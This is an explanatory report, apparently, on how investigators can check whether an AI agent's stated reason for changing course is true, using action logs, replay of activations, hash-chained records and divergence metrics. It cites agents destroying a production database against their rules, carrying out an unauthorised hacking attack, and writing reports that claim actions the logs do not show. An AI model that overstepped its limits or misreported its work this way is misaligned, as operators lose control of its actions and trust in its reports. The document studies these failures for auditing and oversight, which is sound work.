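# Checking an AI agent's account of why it changed course

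## What the agent claims when it says a conflict changed its mind

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, which are software functions that do things like read a file, run a command or send a message. Agents often depart from their original plan, and they can usually give a reason. One reason they give is that the goal conflicted with a policy. The people responsible for the agent may want to act on that explanation, perhaps by loosening the policy or by giving more freedom to an agent that seems to respect its limits. They first need to know whether the explanation is true. This is hard to check because the explanation makes several claims, and the evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

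### Agents, goals and policies

Definitions of an agent differ mainly in how much they require. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, counts any AI system that has tools for taking actions. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, also requires the system to pursue an objective in a continuing loop with its environment, in which it observes, updates its state, chooses an action and adjusts to the result. A chatbot answering one question doesn't qualify, nor does a script that runs the same commands whatever happens.

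*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes the loop for robots and notes that coding agents use the same one. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness or scaffold, gathers the context. The model reads it and picks a tool call. The harness runs the call and adds the result to the context, and the model reads the context again. A response with no tool call ends the task, and its text reports the outcome.

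The model acts on files only by writing requests. The harness carries them out and can record the requests and their results in an action log. By the time the model writes its final message, its input includes much of that history. It can therefore write a sensible account of the task just as an outsider with the transcript could, which is the main reason such accounts are hard to check.

In this report, the goal is the outcome the user or operator asks for. A policy is a rule that limits how the agent may pursue the goal (in reinforcement learning, the word instead means a mapping from situations to actions). The plan is what the agent says it will do. A course change is the point where the agent's actions depart from the plan, and the self-report is the agent's statement of what it did and why. Many models also write reasoning text, or chain of thought, before they act or answer.

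Agents often change course. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied 5,851 recorded sessions of developers working with coding agents. In the 2,646 sessions with both a recoverable plan and a log, the agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their stated steps. Since agents routinely drop steps, a dropped step can be explained without a policy conflict.

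A policy can reach the model by two routes, and the route affects how it can be tested. An operator can write the policy into the prompt, where anyone can remove it before running the task again. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a test that removed one requirement, to use the whole available budget, from the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model reads before its task) and left the rest unchanged. GPT-5-Mini kept perfectly to its goal with the requirement in place and struggled without it.

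Training is the other route. A model's learned wariness of destroying data is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training sets, so it can't be removed by deleting a line. Retraining without it would produce a different model from the one whose behaviour needs explaining.

Learned and written policies can also conflict. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a rule in the system prompt and planted code comments opposing it. One rule required the agent to save time by relying on a cached login check. GPT-5 mini increasingly broke that rule in favour of the more secure practice, and by the ninth of twelve requests it did so in every run. When the rule required the secure practice and the comments favoured saving time, it showed no comparable drift. Saebo and colleagues take this as a sign that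 learned values can override the prompt, though they acknowledge doing little causal analysis. An agent that cites "the policy" may therefore be citing a line in its prompt when a trained habit caused the change.

### From tokens to an action

Most language models are transformers, and a transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has an ID number, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains, and a lookup table turns the ID into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms the vectors, and a step called attention brings in information from other tokens. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, describe a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, in which each layer adds its results to a running total. Leaving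 out some rescaling, the computation at one token position is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_u h_L)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is what attention adds, and $m_\ell$ is what a small feed-forward network adds. After the last layer $L$, the matrix $W_u$ turns the vector at the final position into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities $p$. The software picks a token according to $p$, appends it and runs the computation again. A command to delete a storage volume comes about in this way, and so does a sentence explaining why the agent stopped deleting.

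The vectors a model computes as it runs are its activations, and they make up its internal state. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a property from the activations. Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations during a run to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### An invented case

In an invented case, a company gives an agent the goal of cutting its storage costs. A policy in the system prompt forbids the agent to delete retained data without approval. Retained data is data the company has to keep for a set period. There are two batches of old data, both batches contain some retained files, and nobody has approved any deletions.

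```
Plan:  list volumes > check owners > delete batch 1 > delete batch 2 > report
Log:   list volumes > delete batch 1 > permission error > archive batch 2 > report
```

The storage system returns the permission error in response to the delete command. The agent writes in its report, "I stopped deleting because the cost target conflicted with the retention policy."

An agent's statement that a conflict changed its mind can sound reasonable, and real agents write more elaborate explanations. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry in its incident monitor, reports that an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 wiped the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform. Gizmodo printed the agent's explanation. The agent said it had decided on its own to "fix" a credential mismatch, and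 wrote, "I violated every principle I was given". It then listed its failures, including guessing where it should have verified and running a destructive action that nobody asked for. This confession is useful as an account of what the agent did, because it can be compared with the damage. It is much weaker evidence of what led the model to act, because anyone with the transcript and the list of rules could have written it.

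### Four claims in one sentence

The storage agent's sentence makes these claims:

1. The course changed. The agent was deleting, or was about to, and then did something else.
2. The model represented the conflict. When the agent turned to archiving, its internal state registered that the cost target and the retention policy collided.
3. The conflict caused the change. Without it, the agent would have gone on deleting.
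4. The report has access to the cause. The sentence draws on that internal state and is not a later reconstruction from the visible text.

The plan and the log are enough to establish whether the agent changed course, without looking inside the model. Here they support the agent's claim, because batch 2 was due for deletion and was archived instead. Self-reports can be wrong even about what an agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give the example of an agent that claimed to have pushed its changes to a remote server when the log contained no push command.

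A real course change can happen without the model representing any conflict. For example, the delete command fails and the model picks an archive command that also saves money, with the retention policy playing no part. Evidence against this explanation would include reasoning text that named the conflict before the archive command, or a probe that detected the conflict in the activations. The probe would have to detect more than the policy itself. The policy's words are in the prompt and the model processes them at every step, so some trace of "retention" in the internal state is to be expected whether or not there was a conflict. An investigator needs to find a conflict trace, which is a feature that appears when goal and policy conflict, is absent from matched cases where they don't, and comes before the course change.

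A probe that finds nothing doesn't refute the agent's claim either. Kulumba and colleagues studied a model with a planted trigger, a few Latin words that switch its output from English to French. Their probes classified the triggered text as English through much of the network, yet disrupting the activations at the last token position in those layers stopped the switch.

A model can also represent a conflict that has no effect on what it does. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. One agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was potentially outside the scope of its task and arguably unauthorised, and then continued. According to the essay, outside investigators found that agents often raised such concerns but rarely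 stopped because of them. Something similar happens within a single answer. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers tricked a model into starting to give bomb-making instructions. The model detected that it should refuse, but features that favour grammatical coherence led it to finish the sentence before refusing.

Readable activations are thus poor evidence of cause. *Representation Without Control* (2026) makes the general point that a variable can be present in the activations, and easy for a probe to read, without governing the choice. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), asks researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network. In the arithmetic essay, the author trained a model of about 600,000 parameters to add three-digit numbers,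 and probes read the output digits perfectly. When the author transplanted activations from one sum into another, some of the apparent mechanisms changed the answer as predicted, while others looked convincing on the first examples and failed on new ones.

Finding evidence of a cause requires changing something and seeing whether the result changes. Anthropic's researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered Austin. After they replaced the model's internal concept of Texas with that of California, it answered Sacramento. For the storage agent, the simplest change is to remove the retention policy from the prompt and run the decision again.

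The remaining question, the problem of introspection, is whether the agent has access to the cause it reports. Even if the conflict did cause the change, the agent might have inferred this from the transcript, which shows a policy and a halted deletion. Its account would then be a correct guess, and its next guess might be wrong. Anthropic's researchers found a wrong account when they studied how a model adds 36 and 59. The model ran two computations in parallel, one for the rough size of the answer and one for the last digit, but when asked how it had got 95, it described carrying the 1, as taught in school. To test for access, an investigator would have to alter the agent's internal state while leaving the visible text alone, and see whether the report changes to match.

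Some automated systems avoid this problem. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes an agent that follows policies written as logical rules. In one example, it schedules nurses' shifts. If a user asks why it gave a nurse a particular day off, the system constructs an alternative in which the nurse does not get that day off, finds the policy this alternative violates, and presents that policy as the reason. The system calculates this reason from the rules themselves, whereas a language model's stated reason is more generated text.

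The causal claim presupposes that the agent changed course and that it represented a conflict, but the access claim requires only a represented conflict that the agent's report can draw on. An agent could therefore report a real conflict accurately and still be wrong that it made any difference.

### Rival explanations

The permission error is the most obvious alternative explanation. The agent tried to delete, the storage system refused, and the agent tried archiving next. If the error alone explains the change, the agent would have archived batch 2 even with no retention policy in its prompt, and it would have kept deleting despite the policy if the first command had succeeded. Both explanations could also be partly true. The error may have led the model to reconsider the policy, or the storage system may have refused because the files were under retention, in which case the agent's sentence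 is partly right.

A hint from the user is harder to spot because it may be in an earlier message, which a list of tool calls would leave out. A remark such as "Do be careful with the old backups" would be enough. In one experiment, Saebo and colleagues instructed GPT-5 mini to pass on user records without anonymising them. The agent's violations of this instruction went from none to nearly constant when the code included comments in favour of privacy.

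Agents also lose track of things. Saebo and colleagues found that violations tended to rise as the context grew, and that some violations in runs without hostile comments looked more like failures to follow the rule than decisions to break it. The storage agent skipped its owner check and never mentioned it. Whatever caused that may also have caused the switch to archiving.

Chance can also affect what the agent does. The model produces probabilities and the software samples from them, so the same context could lead to deletion in one run and archiving in the next. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software take the most likely token every time, should remove this variation, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note that it does not do so reliably in practice.

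Unlike these, the stock excuse explains why the agent wrote the sentence but not why it changed course. A model has seen many people cite policy as a respectable reason for stopping, and may produce the phrase whatever made it stop. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) argues that when a goal and a safety constraint conflict strongly, agents' explanations stay fluent but become less informative about the real criteria for the decision. The same explanation can then give the agent's actual reasons in one setting and be a rationalisation in another, so readers can't tell which it is from the wording alone.

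### The order of the checks

Recording comes first, since an investigator can recover the activations later only from the exact tokens and the same weights. Comparing the report with the log and the reasoning text takes little effort and can immediately show that the agent's claim is false. The investigator then re-runs the task without the policy before searching for a conflict inside the model. A conflict has to be represented before it can cause anything, but the re-run comes first because it needs no access to the weights and can narrow the search. If the storage agent archives batch 2 just as often without the retention policy, the written policy probably didn't stop it, and the investigator can look inside the model for a learned one.

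The next steps, which are worth taking only after that, are to look for a conflict trace, translate internal states into words to compare with the report, and test whether the model can observe such states at all. Many operators can do none of this because they rent the model from a company that keeps the weights and have saved only the final message. They have to decide how far to believe the agent based on its past record and what is known about such reports.

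## What must be recorded before the claim can be checked

Someone who has only the storage agent's final message can't tell whether the agent deleted any files, let alone why it stopped. For cases like this, Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, borrows a method from financial auditing. Before reading any evidence, the auditor writes down which policy and version the claim refers to, which actions and dates it covers, which records would settle it, who writes those records, and what would count as support. The auditor then judges the claim "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable", and must name the missing record if the verdict is "undecidable".

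Zhao designed the method for claims about behaviour, such as a firm's claim that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. It can't check claims about intent, because even perfect records don't show what the person who clicked "approve" was thinking. With the right records, however, an investigator can recompute much of what a language model computed, which nobody can do for a person's decision.

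### The items in the record

The operator has to keep the whole prompt, including the exact version of the policy. If the agent ran in March and the company rewrote its retention policy in April, an investigator who removed the April wording and re-ran the task would be testing a rule the agent never saw. Without the March wording, nobody can test whether the conflict caused the change. Nor can anyone recover the agent's internal state to check whether the model represented the conflict and whether the report draws on that representation. The prompt also includes the tool definitions that the harness supplies, which can contain a policy in a line such as "fails on retained files". A policy learned in training is recorded only in the model's weights.

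Missing messages mainly make the causal claim harder to check. If the log omits the user's "Do be careful with the old backups", any re-run puts the agent in a different situation from the original. The agent might then keep deleting with or without the policy, and the investigator would conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the policy had no effect on the original run.

Tool calls and their results establish whether the agent changed course at all. The record must include each call's arguments as well as the name of the action. Zhao points out that the seven minimum audit fields in a draft internet standard for agent identity, current in September 2026, cover the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. In the storage case, a log with only those fields would show a delete and an archive but not which batch either one affected. The results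 must also be recorded in full, because "permission denied" and "permission denied: file under retention" support different explanations.

*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti et al., 2026) generates explanations purely from logs and separates what the agent wrote from what its environment returned. That separation is worth copying because an agent's own words can also appear in the log. If the agent typed "blocked by policy" into the comment field of a tool call, that entry only repeats the agent's account and isn't evidence that the storage system applied a policy.

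The record also needs the plan as the agent wrote it before the first deletion. A plan that the agent restates in its final report may have changed to fit what happened.

The reasoning text is the most easily obtained evidence that the model represented a conflict, provided the text is complete and its place in the sequence is clear. A sentence about the retention policy written before the archive command is much stronger evidence than the same sentence written afterwards. The reasoning was also part of the model's input when it chose its next action. If it is missing, the investigator can't recover the internal state at that moment, and so can't check the claims about representation and access. The investigator can still test a weaker form of the causal claim by re-running the task from the last point at which the input is complete.

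Sampling settings are the temperature, any rule that excludes unlikely tokens, and the seed that starts the random number generator. They matter to the causal claim because the agent may have switched by chance. An investigator who has the tokens and the weights can compute the probabilities the model gave "delete" and "archive" at the point of the switch, but needs the settings to work out how likely the software was to pick each one. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends keeping both the settings the operator requested and those the harness actually sent to the provider, and warns that a seed doesn't guarantee that a remote service will produce the same output again.

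The exact weights are needed to examine the model's internal state and check whether it represented the conflict and had access to that representation when it wrote the report. A re-run on a successor model tests different weights. A product name may not identify the weights, even when they are public. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on verifying what a model provider ran, reports that some companies hosting the open model Kimi K2 reached only 61 to 72% similarity to a reference version on rough statistics of its tool calls. Hosts also compress weights to save memory, so the record should include the host and the numerical format.

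### What ordinary logs leave out

Many production logs fall well short of this. Cloudflare, which hosts agents, warns in its documentation that traces from its tracing service are "not a complete or lossless record of a conversation". One supported framework stores messages and tool contents by default, but another doesn't. The service may also truncate long messages and reasoning. It keeps traces for three days on the free plan and seven on the paid one, so a company that started asking about the storage agent two weeks later would find no traces. These limits are sensible for debugging, and Cloudflare also has privacy in mind.

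Some recorders built for disputes leave out the model's reasoning on purpose. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that logs eight things about each action, including the proposed tool call, the verdict of any automated guardrail, the policy version, the human approval and the effects. It excludes reasoning text because that text varies between providers and versions, raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and may be off limits to customers under the provider's contract. Those are real obstacles, but the resulting log could establish exactly what the storage agent did and under which policy while holding almost nothing about whether the model registered a conflict. The system can encrypt the contents of each entry and release the key for a single event, so an operator whose contract allows it could store reasoning text that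 way.

The law does little to fill the gap. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring after sale, and to monitoring in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the time of each use and the database searched. It doesn't mention activations, reasoning text or any other internal state. A provider could read "events" broadly, but the wording doesn't require it to. An agent that tidies up storage probably isn't high-risk anyway. A July 2026 amendment also postponed the duty. It moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk uses, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and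 to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

### Altered and missing entries

A company that wants to show its agent respected the retention policy has a reason to edit the log afterwards, for instance by adding a policy that the original prompt didn't contain. Hash chains make such edits detectable. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character changes the fingerprint. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if someone alters the prompt in entry 3, that entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 4.

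The forger can respond by recomputing every later hash. To prevent this, somebody outside the forger's control has to hold a copy of a recent hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues combine the entries of each batch $t$ into one hash $M_t$ and link the batches:

$$R_t = H(M_t \parallel R_{t-1})$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, the bars mean the two values are joined end to end, and $R_t$ is a 32-byte number that the system publishes on a blockchain. Rewriting an old batch would change every later $R$, so the published values would expose it. In tests on synthetic agent workloads, the system caught all edits, deletions and reorderings and raised no false alarms. It added about 48 microseconds per event, and publishing cost $2.30 per 100,000 events with batches of 100.

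A hash chain can't detect events that were never logged, and Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness isn't one of their goals. Zhao gives an example in which an agent's signed log passes every check and contains three emails, while the company's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The auditor can't be sure that the agent sent the fourth, because a person may have used the same account.

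Finding an omission requires a second record from a different writer, which agents usually don't have. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them only the harness wrote the record. When language models and a panel of people read such records, the best reader noticed only half of the researchers' alterations. Zhao reports a more direct test from the same line of work, in which a hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

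The storage system's own log could serve as a second record of the storage agent's deletions. The model provider receives every request the harness sends, so its logs could confirm the prompt. Zhao also proves that contradicting a claim and supporting it require different evidence. One authenticated violation is enough to contradict a claim that an agent always followed a policy, as long as the approval records are complete. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that would have revealed any violation.

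### Replaying the run

None of these records contains the model's activations, and in most cases none needs to. In a standard transformer, the vector at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$ depends only on the tokens so far and the weights:

$$h_{\ell,t} = F_\ell(x_1, \dots, x_t;\, \theta)$$

The $x$ values are token numbers, $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $F_\ell$ is the computation up to layer $\ell$. Randomness enters only when the software picks the next token, and the log contains the token it picked. An investigator can therefore recover the activations by replay, which means feeding the recorded tokens through the same weights. Replay is faster than the original run because the model can process all the recorded tokens in parallel instead of producing them one at a time. Karvonen and colleagues put its throughput at three to five times that of the original run.

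The saving in storage is enormous. Take a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per vector, at 2 bytes per number. Saving the vector after every layer takes 80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes for each token. For a run of 100,000 tokens, which is not unusual for an agent, the totals are:

| Stored | Per token | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors after all 80 layers | 1.31 MB | 131 GB |
| Vector after one layer | 16.4 KB | 1.6 GB |
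| Token numbers, 4 bytes each | 4 bytes | 0.4 MB |

A model of this shape has about 70 billion weights, which take up roughly 140 GB. A full activation log of one run would be nearly as big, and each run would need its own log, whereas one copy of the weights is enough for all runs. Saving one layer's activations is practical for important runs, but the operator would have to know in advance which layer a probe will use.

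The log should include the token IDs as well as the text, because the same text can sometimes split into tokens in more than one way, and a readable transcript usually leaves out the markers that the harness adds between messages.

Replay will also work on text that the model never wrote. Karvonen and colleagues make this point about checks that compare activations: a dishonest provider could invent a transcript, run it through the model and present activations that match perfectly. The match shows only that the model could have read the text. The sampling seed helps here. Many systems choose a token by adding random noise to each token's score and taking the highest total:

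$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i\,(s_i + T g_i)$$

In this formula, $s_i$ is the model's score for token $i$, $T$ is the temperature, and $g_i$ is noise that the seed determines. An investigator who knows the seed can recompute the totals and check whether the logged token has the highest one. In the experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched in honest runs. Tokens in a reasoning passage inserted later should match far less often.

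### What breaks a replay

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The same request can therefore give slightly different numbers depending on how busy the server is.

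Slight numerical differences can change which token a model picks when two are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models on twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size, always taking the most likely token. In one pair of runs, the model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in the first. In the second, "have" scored higher, by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the answers diverged from there. Across the twelve setups, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points at a common 16-bit precision and zero at 32-bit. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt through a large Qwen model produced 80 different outputs.

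Those results concern regenerating the text, and replay is much less fragile. A regenerated run can go off course at the first flipped token, but in a replay the investigator supplies every token, so a rounding error can't change what the model reads next. The recovered activations will differ from the originals in their last digits, but a probe should give nearly the same reading unless its score was already close to the cut-off. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to replay because they send each token to a few specialised sub-networks. The choice of sub-networks can depend on which other requests share the batch, as Karvonen and colleagues note, so a replayed token may go through a different computation from the original.

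Engineers can remove most of the variation if they act before the run. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer affects the result, which made them slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for a public model server that ran about 34% slower on average, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's version. It gave a single output in every repeated test, while the normal mode gave up to 18, but it didn't yet support mixture-of-experts models. Newer work tries to reduce the slowdown. *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens the fast way, checks them with a repeatable computation and rolls back any that don't match. *CoRun* (2026) argues that repeatability doesn't require full independence from batch size, and relies on scheduling and padding. Even with these methods, a different chip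 or software version may give different numbers, so both belong in the record.

The other failures come from missing tokens. Some providers return only a summary of the model's reasoning, or leave the reasoning out entirely. Replaying a summary would recover the state of a model that had read the summary, not the state the agent was in when it chose to archive.

Compaction causes a similar problem. When a conversation grows too long for the model's context window, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary. A log of the full conversation then includes text that was missing from the model's later requests. If the summary dropped the retention policy, replaying the full log would restore the policy to the model's input, and a probe might find a conflict that wasn't there during the run. To avoid this, the harness should log every request exactly as it sent it. *The Log is the Agent*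 (2026) describes a system that indexes each stored response by a hash of the entire request, including the tool definitions. That system's "replay" returns the stored responses without calling the model, so it reconstructs the agent's path but recovers no activations.

Providers also update and retire models. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, does not guarantee exact reproduction of calls to hosted models because "Re-running a prompt next month is a new experiment." If the provider deletes the old weights, nobody can recompute the activations from a log.

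Replay also works only if the tokens carry everything that passes from one step to the next. Some experimental models feed an internal vector back into themselves for several steps before they write a word. If those steps involve no randomness, an investigator can recompute them, but rounding errors can build up with no recorded tokens to correct them. If the model keeps a memory between tasks, or updates its weights as it works, the investigator needs a copy of the memory or weights from the time of the decision.

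Only the company that holds a closed model's weights, or an outsider it gives access to, can replay a run. The operator may have the prompt and tool results, while the company has the weights and the full reasoning. If the company deletes the reasoning after 30 days, neither can reconstruct the run after that. An operator who expects to need a replay should therefore agree with the company beforehand on what it will keep, for how long, and whether it will run probes on request. The operator would still rely on the company's word. A small fingerprint of the activations, made during the run, would let an independent auditor with access to the weights confirm that the replay used the same model. According to Karvonen and colleagues, such fingerprints typically take 5 to 20 bytes per token, or at most 2 MB for the 100,000-token run.

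### Agents that record their conflicts

Some older kinds of agent make all this unnecessary because their designers represented conflict explicitly in the program. A belief-desire-intention agent keeps separate lists of its beliefs, its goals and the plans it has committed to. *Detecting and Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff, 2003) describes giving such agents summaries of the conditions each goal needs and the effects its plans may have. The agent can compare these summaries to find a step that would undo something another goal depends on, and then delay that step. A storage agent of this type would have one goal that needs the retained files to exist and a plan that would delete them. The program would find the conflict by comparing the two entries, and could write both to its log.

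Soar, a general problem-solving architecture described in *SOAR: An Architecture for General Intelligence* (Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1987), does something similar at the moment of choice. Its rules propose actions and assign preferences among them. If the preferences don't settle the choice, Soar reaches an impasse. In a conflict impasse, for example, one rule ranks deleting above archiving and another ranks archiving above deleting. Soar then creates a subgoal to resolve the impasse, and its working memory holds a description of the impasse and the competing options. An explanation program can look this up instead of guessing, but it must do so before Soar resolves the impasse and discards the subgoal, or else read a saved trace.

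These records cover only the conflicts that the rules express. If a Soar rule prohibited deletion, the program would drop that option and archive the files without an impasse, and the explanation would have to cite the prohibition. Within that limit, the records are trustworthy because they come from the rules that produce the behaviour, as the nurse-scheduling system's explanations do. A harness can place a rule-based check around a language model, and the guardrail verdicts in the log of Bindschaedler and colleagues are records of such a check. A verdict would prove that the guardrail found a conflict between the delete command and the retention policy, but the model could still have switched to archiving for some other reason.

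## Comparing the report with the action log and the written reasoning

The storage agent wrote, "I stopped deleting because the cost target conflicted with the retention policy." An investigator can check directly in the action log whether the agent stopped deleting. The log can't show whether the stated reason is true, but it records the events around the change, which can help the investigator see which other explanations are still possible.

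The first step is to compare the plan with the log and find where they first differ. They first differ at the skipped owner check, which is earlier than the agent's sentence suggests. The agent then tried to delete batch 1, received a permission error and archived batch 2. It departed from the plan twice but explained only the later departure.

"Stopped deleting" also gives the agent too much credit. The agent issued one delete command, which failed, so it never deleted anything unless the command removed some files before the error.

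The permission error was the last result the model read before it chose to archive. That timing doesn't prove that the error caused the change, but the log contains stronger evidence against the agent's explanation. Both batches contained retained files, nobody had approved any deletion, and the policy was in the prompt from the start, so the goal conflicted with the policy as much over batch 1 as over batch 2. Yet the agent tried to delete batch 1. The obvious difference with batch 2 was that the agent had already read the error. Its explanation could still be true if the error led the model to consider a policy it had ignored until then. The log can't show whether that happened, but the reasoning text might.

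### Measuring the gaps between plan, log and report

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich made this kind of comparison across their 5,851 coding sessions, which contained 355,942 tool calls. About 83% of the sessions used a single product, Claude Code. For each session, they turned the agent's stated plan, the log of its tool calls and its final message into sequences of actions, and classed each action as reading, writing, executing commands, using the network, organising work, or other.

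Their measure of how far the agent departed from its plan is

$$\mathrm{Div}(P,L) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(P,L)}{|P|}$$

where $P$ is the plan, $L$ is the log and $|P|$ is the number of planned steps. LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, meaning the longest series of steps that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Divergence is 0 if the agent carried out every planned step in order, and 1 if it carried out none.

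The storage agent planned five steps. Three of them (listing the volumes, deleting batch 1 and reporting) appear in the log in the planned order, if the failed delete command counts as carrying out the step. The agent's divergence is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

That calculation uses a separate label for each action. Under the study's six action types, the two planned deletions and the archive command would probably all count as executing commands. If so, the longest common subsequence would have four steps and divergence would fall to 0.2, with all of the remaining divergence coming from the missing owner check. The measure would miss the switch from deleting to archiving, which the agent was explaining. An investigator needs labels that distinguish the action the policy forbids from the one the agent took instead.

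Divergence from the plan averaged 0.357 in the 2,646 sessions that had both a recoverable plan and a log. It did not predict whether a developer later changed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35), so even a large divergence is weak evidence that something went wrong.

The second measure, omission, is the share of logged actions that the report never mentions:

$$\mathrm{Om}(L,R) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of actions in } L \text{ that a claim in } R \text{ refers to}}{|L|}$$

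Here $R$ is the report. Omission averaged 0.906 across 5,115 sessions, so reports referred to an average of 9.4% of the agents' actions. Much of this omission is unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Still, readers learn little about the process from the reports. When the researchers gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken, its lists scored an average of 0.20 against the real logs, where 1 is a perfect match. Reports were about equally incomplete whether or not the agent had kept to its plan.

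The storage agent's sentence mentions only one of its four logged actions, the delete command, so its omission score is 0.75. It leaves out the archiving, which the agent did instead of deleting. It also leaves out the permission error, but this doesn't affect the score because the formula counts only actions, and an error is a result. A report could therefore mention every action, get a perfect omission score of 0, and still leave out the most likely reason for the change.

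Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also wanted to know whether agents' reports drift back towards plans that the agents had abandoned. They called this repair and measured it by comparing how much of the report fits into the plan with how much fits into the log:

$$\mathrm{Rep} = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(R,P)}{|R|} - \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$$

Suppose the storage agent had written, "I listed the volumes, checked their owners and deleted both batches." All four claims match the plan and only two match the log, so repair would be 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A negative score means the report is closer to what the agent did than to what it planned.

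Over the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median score was exactly zero, so reports didn't generally favour the plan. Reports tended to favour the plan more when agents departed further from it, with a Spearman correlation (a correlation between rankings) of 0.55. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say that this doesn't show any intent to mislead.

Part of the correlation follows from the definitions. If the log contains every planned step in order, anything in the report that matches the plan must also match the log, and repair can't be above zero. More generally,

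$$\mathrm{Rep} \le \mathrm{Div} \times \frac{|P|}{|R|}$$

With six planned steps and four claims, the study's medians, a session with a divergence of 0.2 can't have a repair score above 0.3. A session with high divergence has no such limit in practice. The researchers checked that the lengths of the three sequences didn't explain the relationship between divergence and repair, but that check doesn't remove the limit. Agents may well tidy their accounts to fit their plans, but the correlation of 0.55 probably overstates the strength of this tendency.

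The storage agent did something different by announcing its change of course and giving a reason for it. The researchers sorted claims into those about what an agent did, what it didn't do and what it achieved, but they had no measure for whether a reason is true. An investigator can use the study's measures to check the storage agent's claim that it changed course, but needs other evidence to check the rest of its account.

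### When a model judges the claims

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model read the log and judge the claims in a report that simple text matching couldn't settle. They then coded 99 of those claims by hand without looking at the model's verdicts.

| Hand coding | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 29 | 7 |
| Unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The verdicts agreed on 55 of the 99 claims, or 56%. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for the agreement expected by chance, which here is 45%:

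$$\kappa = \frac{0.556 - 0.455}{1 - 0.455} = 0.185$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The model also erred mostly toward leniency, accepting 37 of the 63 claims that hand coding found unsupported. The researchers therefore concluded only that the true share of unsupported claims is probably higher than the model's overall estimate of 35%. The omission result depends partly on the same model's matches, but a lenient judge would count too many actions as mentioned, so the real share of actions mentioned may be below 9.4%.

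These were the harder claims, and the judge was a small model from 2025, so a better model might do well. Some of the claims marked unsupported in hand coding are easy to check against the log. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log showed only searches through the test files and no test run. Another said it had created a numbered pull request, a proposal to merge code, when it had only inspected existing work. For an important claim, a person should find the log entry that would make it true. "I stopped deleting" is easy to check here because the log is short. In a session with thousands of calls, checking it would mean searching for every command that can remove a file.

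### Where the policy appears in the reasoning

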